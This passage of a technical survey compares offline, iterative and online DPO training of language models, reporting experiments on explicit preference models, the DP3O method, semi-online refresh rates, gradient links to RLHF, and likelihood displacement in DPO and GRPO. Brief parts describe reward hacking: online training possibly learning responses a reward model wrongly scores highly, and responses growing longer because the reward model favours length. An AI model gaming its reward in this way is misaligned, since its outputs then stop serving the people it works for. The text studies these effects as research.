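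Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) proposed a different main cause in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They argue that iterative DPO does better than offline DPO, which has only its implicit reward, largely because it uses a separate reward model, which they call an explicit preference model.

The controlled experiment used Pythia 2.8B and 4,700 training prompts from Anthropic-HH. A larger model based on Mistral 7B provided the preference labels and judged the finished models. The explicit preference model had the same architecture and starting weights as the policy and was trained on the same pairs as offline DPO. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts. For each prompt, the policy generated eight responses, and the preference model selected the best and worst to form a pair.

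Zhang and colleagues report an average of two win rates, one against the SFT model and one against the chosen responses in the dataset. Their ablations make it possible to look at the two proposed causes separately:

| Responses | No explicit preference model (%) | Explicit model, winner and loser labels (%) | Explicit model, probabilities as labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 63.26 | not reported | 67.95 |
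| New responses in each round | 66.76 | 72.69 | 74.25 |

In the bottom left cell, iterative DPO used the policy's implicit reward to pick the pairs, without an explicit preference model, and beat offline DPO by 3.5 points. Adding the explicit model raised the score by another 5.9 points, so the labels accounted for more than half of the total difference of 9.4 points.

The relative effects differ in the last column, where both methods used the explicit model's probabilities and new responses raised the win rate by 6.3 points. The explicit model alone raised offline DPO's win rate by 4.7 points. New responses and a separate preference model thus had effects of similar size, and each was more useful when the other was present. The paper says that on-policy data are probably part of the explanation, but its abstract emphasizes the preference model.

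The gain from implicit labels is a little surprising, because Tang and colleagues found that policies could not classify their own samples better than chance. Differences in method may explain this. Picking the best and worst of eight responses gives pairs that differ more than two random samples do, and Tang and colleagues trained different models with IPO.

### Why a separate model may learn more from the same pairs

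In the controlled experiment, the explicit preference model predicted the golden model's preferences more accurately than the DPO policy. According to the paper's main text, all runs used the same learning rate and batch size, but the appendix lists a learning rate of 0.00001 for the preference model and 0.000001 for DPO. The preference model may therefore have fitted the data better partly because its weights could change faster. With 4,700 prompts and batches of 64, DPO made only about 73 updates.

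In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to the training pairs and trained a DPO model and an explicit model for three passes with Pythia 1.4B, using the same learning rate for both. DPO's training loss fell almost to zero, which means that it memorized the random labels. The explicit model's loss stayed near the level of guessing. On validation pairs with the correct labels, DPO's loss rose while the explicit model's hardly changed.

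This supports the suggestion by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that reward models protect RLHF by not fitting every label perfectly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the output layers. The explicit model's reward comes from one layer with about 2,000 weights, while the implicit reward sums log ratios over every token and uses an output layer with about 103 million weights. This difference in size does not settle the explanation, because the two models otherwise have the same design, and training can also change more than a billion weights in each. But the random-label test does show that training made the two models behave differently.

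### Putting the preference model into an offline loss

Zhang and colleagues used this finding to build an offline method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O). It first fits an explicit preference model to the pairs. That model then estimates the probability p̂ that the chosen response is better, and DP3O uses

q = α + (1 − α)p̂

as a soft label, where α is between 0 and 1. The loss on a pair is then the average DPO loss that would result if a fraction q of repeated labels favored the chosen response. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO. If α = 0.2 and the preference model gives the chosen response a 75% chance, q is 0.8 and the best margin is about 1.4 instead of infinite.

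Like DPO's, this loss depends only on the margin, so both responses can still become less likely.

DP3O recovered about half the difference between offline and iterative DPO in the controlled experiment. It also beat the 64.59% reached by an earlier method from Fisch and colleagues, which trains the implicit reward to reproduce a reward model's scores. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. Results were worse when an implicit preference model supplied the soft labels instead, so soft labels alone don't explain the gain.

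The benefit was modest on larger models. With UltraFeedback, DP3O raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B. MT-Bench scores did not change. The baseline results came from another paper, so small differences in set-up could affect the comparison.

The advantage of iterative training also depended on the quality of the labels. Zhang and colleagues repeated the controlled experiment with label noise, in which each judgment had a fixed chance of being reversed:

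| Chance of reversal (%) | DPO (%) | DP3O (%) | Iterative DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| 30 | 49.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| 45 | 37.6 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

With 45% of preferences reversed, iterative DPO won only 17% of comparisons with the SFT model it started from. Each round selected the responses that an inaccurate preference model ranked highest and lowest, then trained on those choices as if they were certain. This discarded the uncertainty that a preference model's probabilities can express. New responses therefore help only if they can be judged accurately enough.

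### What still differs between the methods

New responses need labels, so switching from offline to online data usually also changes the source of the labels, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate. In the online arm of Tang and colleagues' experiment, a separate preference model labeled every pair. That model read both responses together, whereas an implicit reward scores each one alone. The shuffled-data test avoids this problem because it uses the same labels as the online run, but it shows only whether the order of the data matters. Zhang and colleagues' test with implicit labels also separates the two changes, but only for one small model on one dataset.

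The online and offline methods also used different amounts of compute. Iterative DPO took almost three times as long as offline DPO in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and PPO made up to 16 passes where DPO made one in Xu and colleagues' programming tests. More offline updates may not be a good use of the extra time, since Tang and colleagues ran some offline training for 20,000 steps, five times as many as the online runs, and it still did worse. A fairer comparison might use the same budget to collect and label more pairs, but none of these experiments tested that.

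Policies trained with the same β can end up at different KL distances from the reference model, because DPO does not apply a KL penalty to new responses sampled from the policy. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.1 for both methods, and Zhang and colleagues used one value for all their policies. Some of the differences in those studies could therefore come from how far each policy moved from the reference model. Tang and colleagues controlled for this distance, but they used IPO for both offline and online training, so their result is about training on new responses, not about PPO.

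Tang's and Zhang's groups each used one model as both the source of the true preferences and the final judge. This makes the experiments easier to control because the researchers know exactly which preferences the policy should learn. But those preferences may be easier for another neural network to learn than human preferences. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the true preferences also followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the explicit preference model assumes. In a further test with a different source of preferences, an explicit model still gave better training feedback than two language-model judges, but that test did not compare DP3O with DPO or iterative DPO.

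## Training DPO on the model's own new responses

Because the DPO loss accepts any pair of responses, researchers can keep the loss fixed and vary only the age of the responses.

### The loop

Training on new responses repeats these steps:

1. A copy of the model, the generator, writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model, a language-model judge or an automatic checker scores the responses.
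3. A fixed rule turns the scores into pairs, for example by making the best response the chosen one and the worst the rejected one.
4. The model in training makes one DPO update on these pairs.
5. After every s updates, the generator receives the model's current weights.

At s = 1, every pair comes from the current model and training is fully online. If s exceeds the total number of updates, the generator never changes, and the loop becomes offline DPO on responses from the starting model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls training between these extremes semi-online. A larger s saves time because the generator can produce the responses for all s updates in parallel, without waiting for the trainer.

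In iterative DPO, as in the work of Xiong and colleagues, the model that generates responses is updated once per round. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Guo and colleagues made training fully online by sampling responses from the current model at every step, and used an AI system instead of human judges.

### Mathematics with an automatic checker

Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics they used NuminaMath, a public collection of problems with reference answers, and removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems. A program compared each final answer with the reference. For DPO, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one and skipped problems where all responses were right or all were wrong. For GRPO, they used eight responses per problem.

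The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 50 attempts at each test problem:

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

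Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and NuminaMath. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates was enough to match GRPO. The reported standard errors are about 0.5 points on NuminaMath, 1 to 2 on Math500 and 4 to 7 on AMC23, so the scores are too imprecise to rank the four methods that used new responses.

The offline and online runs used the same checker, so better labels can't explain this gap, though they could explain the gap in some of the earlier comparisons. But the semi-online and online runs also updated the reference model whenever they refreshed the generator, while the offline run kept the starting model as its reference. Some of the gain may come from this weaker constraint to stay close to the starting model.

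Updating the reference model also kept training stable. Without these updates, online DPO on mathematics tended to collapse into very short answers. The starting model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, and the unstable runs exaggerated that pattern.

It is not very surprising that online DPO and GRPO score similarly, because their updates are similar. GRPO's advantages for a problem add up to zero, so the total upward push on the correct responses equals the total downward push on the incorrect ones. Online DPO with one random correct response and one random incorrect response does the same on average, as long as all the pairs have the same weight. The pairs had the same weight in these runs because at s = 1 the reference model equals the current model at every update, so every margin is zero and every weight is 0.5. Apart from GRPO's very weak KL penalty, the two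 methods then differ mainly in noise and in how much weight they give each problem.

### Instruction following with a reward model

For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and trained for 1,500 updates. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses. DPO paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, while GRPO used the scores directly. All the DPO runs kept the starting model as the reference, so these results don't have the complication found in the mathematics results.

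| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

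(The paper's own table seems to have its column headings in the wrong order. The assignment here follows the format of the error estimates and a second table that repeats some of the scores.)

New responses helped much more here than in mathematics. With s = 10, DPO scored above GRPO in three of the four columns but 11 points below it on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. Refreshing every five updates closed most of that gap. Training was too unstable at s = 100, which had worked well in mathematics. This may be because the set of prompts is small. With batches of 32, each prompt appears about three times in 100 updates, each time with responses from the same outdated generator.

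The scores probably overstate the improvement. The online DPO model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family, scored 43.5. But the online DPO model's accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Its responses also grew longer during training because the reward model tends to score longer responses higher. The team selected checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit this effect.

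Training on both tasks at once avoided the loss in mathematics, and that model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2. With training on one task after the other, the Math500 score depended on the order. It was 33.3% when chat came second and 54.7% when mathematics came second.

In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that neither pairing every correct response with every incorrect one nor adding the GRPO loss to DPO substantially changed the results. All of this evidence comes from one starting model, so the refresh rates may not carry over to other models.

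### Why new samples bring DPO closer to RLHF

The derivation of DPO proves that it has the same optimum as RLHF under ideal conditions, but not that the two methods take similar steps toward it. Comparing their gradients shows the role of sampling.

Leave out the prompt and write r̂(y) for the implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). For two responses y and y′, let Δ = r(y) − r(y′) be the difference in true reward and Δ̂ = r̂(y) − r̂(y′) the difference in implicit reward. The KL penalty is the average implicit reward of the model's own samples, so the RLHF objective J is simply the average of r(y) − r̂(y) over those samples. Its gradient is

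∇J = ½ E( (Δ − Δ̂) (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)) ),

where both responses come from the current model. If judgments follow Bradley-Terry, the average DPO step moves along

−∇L = β E( (σ(Δ) − σ(Δ̂)) (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)) ),

where the responses come from whatever process produced the data.

Both formulas favor the response whose lead the model underestimates. One difference is that offline DPO averages over a fixed set of pairs. As training changes the model, more of the responses in that set become ones it would rarely write. Sampling the pairs from the current model removes this difference.

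The remaining difference comes from the logistic function σ. If Δ and Δ̂ are close, then σ(Δ) − σ(Δ̂) is approximately σ′(Δ̂)(Δ − Δ̂), which is the RLHF weight times the slope of σ. That slope is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but 0.045 at a margin of 3, so ordinary online DPO gives too little weight to pairs that the model already separates widely.

One solution is to sample such pairs more often. This is the idea behind a sampler from Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, which they designed for collecting human judgments. The goal is to draw each pair with a probability proportional to π(y)π(y′)/σ′(Δ̂), and the identity

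1/σ′(Δ̂) = 2 + e^Δ̂ + e^(−Δ̂)

turns this into a mixture of two simpler procedures:

- Draw both responses from the current model π.
- Draw one response with probability proportional to π(y)(π(y)/π_ref(y))^β and the other with probability proportional to π(y)(π_ref(y)/π(y))^β.

The odds of using the first procedure rather than the second are 1 to E(e^Δ̂), where the average is over pairs from the current model. In the second procedure, one response comes from a model slightly further from the reference than π, and the other from a model slightly closer to it. At β = 0.1, if a response is 100 times as likely under π as under π_ref, its probability under π is multiplied by 1.58 in the further model and by 0.63 in the closer one, before normalization.

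### When reward differences are large

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove how close this brings DPO to RLHF. Suppose that all true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that Δ̂ is within δ of Δ for every pair. With the PILAF sampler, the online DPO loss on a prompt then has the same gradient as

(2β/Z) ( −J + (1/(4β)) E( ε (Δ − Δ̂)² ) ).

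Z is the average of 1/σ′(Δ̂) and only changes the size of the step. The sampling distribution, Z and ε all count as constants when taking the gradient. The number ε varies from pair to pair, but its size is at most

δ / (6√3 σ′(R_max + δ)).

If ε is small, minimizing the DPO loss amounts to maximizing the RLHF objective. But for large R_max, the slope σ′(R_max + δ) shrinks exponentially as R_max increases, so the error bound grows exponentially.

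The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. At the first update, all implicit rewards are zero and PILAF is the same as sampling from the model. For a pair with reward difference Δ, the RLHF weight, multiplied by the slope of 0.25, is Δ/4, and the DPO weight is σ(Δ) − 0.5:

| Reward difference | RLHF weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.482 |

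When the rewards of two responses differ by 4, DPO gives the pair about half the weight it has in RLHF. At that difference, a judge prefers the better response 98% of the time and can hardly prefer it more often, so the judgments contain little information about how much better it is.

Shi and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters). They multiplied the rewards from a harmlessness model by 0.4, 1 or 4 and trained on 10,000 prompts with three random seeds. As the scale increased, RLHF gained a clear advantage over online DPO, as the theorem predicts. They report this result only in a plot, without the scores.

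The test differs from the theorem in two ways. First, the responses were sampled directly from the current model instead of with PILAF, because the two sampling methods are very similar at β = 0.1. Second, the RLHF runs replaced PPO with a loss that fits the reward differences directly, (Δ − Δ̂)². On new samples, the gradient of this loss has exactly the same direction as that of the RLHF objective. The experiment therefore compares two losses on the same kind of data, so it tests the logistic function's effect more cleanly than a comparison with PPO would.

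The theorem does not directly explain Lanchantin and colleagues' results because it assumes that a judge sometimes prefers the worse response, at the rate Bradley-Terry predicts, whereas their reward model and checker always chose the response with the higher score. With such labels, the DPO weight no longer depends on the size of the reward difference. Shi and colleagues also prove that even PILAF sampling may not close the gap to RLHF if the policy class does not contain the optimum.

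### A case where offline DPO was steadier

Training DPO on new responses doesn't always help. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained models in several languages on the models' own responses, which an external reward model had scored. One experiment compared offline and online DPO on EuroLLM-9B in Danish. Offline DPO raised the average score on seven Danish datasets by about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept that gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model, and its scores varied much more.

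Zhang, Basirat and Elliott suggest that online training creates a feedback loop, in which the model learns to produce responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Offline training uses the reward model only once, before training has changed the model's responses. They didn't test this explanation, and they describe the result as suggestive. The online runs also sampled only 16 responses per prompt to save compute, compared with 64 for the offline data. The best of 64 responses is usually better than the best of 16, so the chosen responses may have been better in the offline runs.

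The choice of test could also explain much of the apparent conflict with Lanchantin and colleagues. The Danish datasets test skills such as reading comprehension and knowledge, while a language model judged the responses on the chat benchmarks. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, online DPO with an external reward model did very well on chat but lowered accuracy in mathematics, so how good an online method looks could depend on which of these results a paper reports.

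*CROCO* also cites a theoretical result by Pan and colleagues (2025) that online DPO reduces to SFT on the chosen responses. A short calculation shows how this can happen. The average of ∇log π(y) over a model's own samples is zero because the probabilities add up to one. If both responses in each pair are independent samples from the current model, the average gradient for the rejected responses is therefore the negative of the average for the chosen ones. At zero margin, all pairs have equal weight, so lowering the log-probabilities of the rejected responses has the same average effect as raising those of the chosen ones, and the average DPO step points in the same direction as an SFT step on the chosen responses.

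Online DPO still differs from imitating a fixed dataset, because the chosen responses are the better half of the model's current responses and improve as the model does. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the better of two new responses also beat its offline version on most datasets. The reduction to SFT therefore can't by itself explain why online DPO failed in Danish.

### Whether new responses end displacement

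Training on new samples removes one cause of displacement. An old rejected response may already be very unlikely, and pushing it down further causes the squeezing effect, which moves probability to the model's most likely output. A rejected response that the model has just written starts out more likely, and so do its typical tokens. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the log probabilities of chosen responses did not fall substantially in their online and semi-online runs on mathematics. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses did not help in those runs, probably because there was little decline to prevent.

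The loop can also correct some harmful shifts in probability. Suppose training to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts probability to "Yes". In offline training, "Yes" never appears in the data, so nothing lowers its probability again. An online generator would soon start writing "Yes", and a good judge would reject it. A fixed generator can't provide this correction until its next refresh. At s = 100, a harmful shift as brief as those in Razin and colleagues' single-prompt runs could begin and end before that refresh.

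But new samples don't change the gradient condition under which both responses in a pair can lose probability. Two samples from the same model are often similar, especially when the model is confident. In the refusal experiment, DPO did harm even though the models had generated all the pairs.

### The same conflict in GRPO

Online reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of some responses, so it can make correct responses less likely too. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem in GRPO. They sampled eight responses to each mathematics problem and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect responses. For each of these problems, they reset the model, made one GRPO update and measured how much the log probability of the correct responses changed. They tested three models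 with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

The correct responses barely gained probability on some problems and lost probability on others. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. Their definition is broader than Razin and colleagues' because it includes small increases. When Deng and colleagues removed the downward push on incorrect responses, the correct ones usually gained much more probability. But with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, some correct responses gained less without it, so the downward push sometimes helps.

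The problems with the smallest gains tended to have incorrect responses that were almost right. In one example, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. An incorrect response lists the primes correctly and explains that only the odd ones count, but leaves out 29 and gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in this response, including those in the valid steps it shares with correct responses.

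The theory extends Razin and colleagues' analysis of hidden vectors to groups. If a share p of the responses is correct, GRPO gives each correct response a weight of w⁺ = √((1 − p)/p) and each incorrect one a weight of w⁻ = √(p/(1 − p)). With six correct responses out of eight, these are 0.58 and 1.73, so each incorrect response gets three times as strong a push as each correct one. A correct response gains less probability, or loses some, as this quantity grows:

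w⁻ Σ α h⁺·h⁻ − w⁺ Σ α h⁺·h.

Here h⁺ is a hidden vector from the correct response in question, h⁻ is one from an incorrect response, and h is one from any correct response. The sums run over all pairs of token positions, and each coefficient α measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. The score resembles CHES but keeps the coefficients that CHES sets to one.

Ranking problems by this score identified five of the ten problems with the smallest gains for one model and six of the ten for another. Random ranking would find about two.

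A model can be learning even when the gain is small. When correct and incorrect responses share a step, the upward and downward pushes on that step's probability largely cancel, which is reasonable because the step doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The zero-average identity also implies that, with very large groups, GRPO and training on only the correct responses would move the model in the same direction on average. With groups of eight, training on only the correct responses mostly raises the probability of those particular texts rather than of correct answers in general.

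The accuracy results fit this view. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% over five benchmarks with GRPO and 39.8% without the downward push, even though removing the push usually raised the probability of correct responses more than GRPO did.

Deng and colleagues' method still lowers the probability of incorrect responses, but it penalizes selected tokens less. It uses the hidden vectors to identify the tokens in incorrect responses that do the most to lower the probability of correct ones. These are often words from valid steps, such as "odd" and "prime" in the example. The method raised the average to 41.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and beat GRPO in all five training settings, by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

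Some of these gains depend on very few problems. The largest, for Qwen2.5-3B, comes mainly from five additional correct answers on AMC, which has 40 problems, while accuracy fell on two of the larger benchmarks. The gains also don't show that displacement caused the lost accuracy, because the method changes both which tokens the model learns from and how likely correct responses become.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theorem to models that use tools such as search engines, with training applied only to the tokens the model generates. It attributes displacement to similar hidden vectors and also to unlikely incorrect responses, because the model's prediction errors on those responses are large. Sampling from the current model makes very unlikely responses rare, but it still occasionally picks an unlikely token, and this is more likely to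 happen in a long response.
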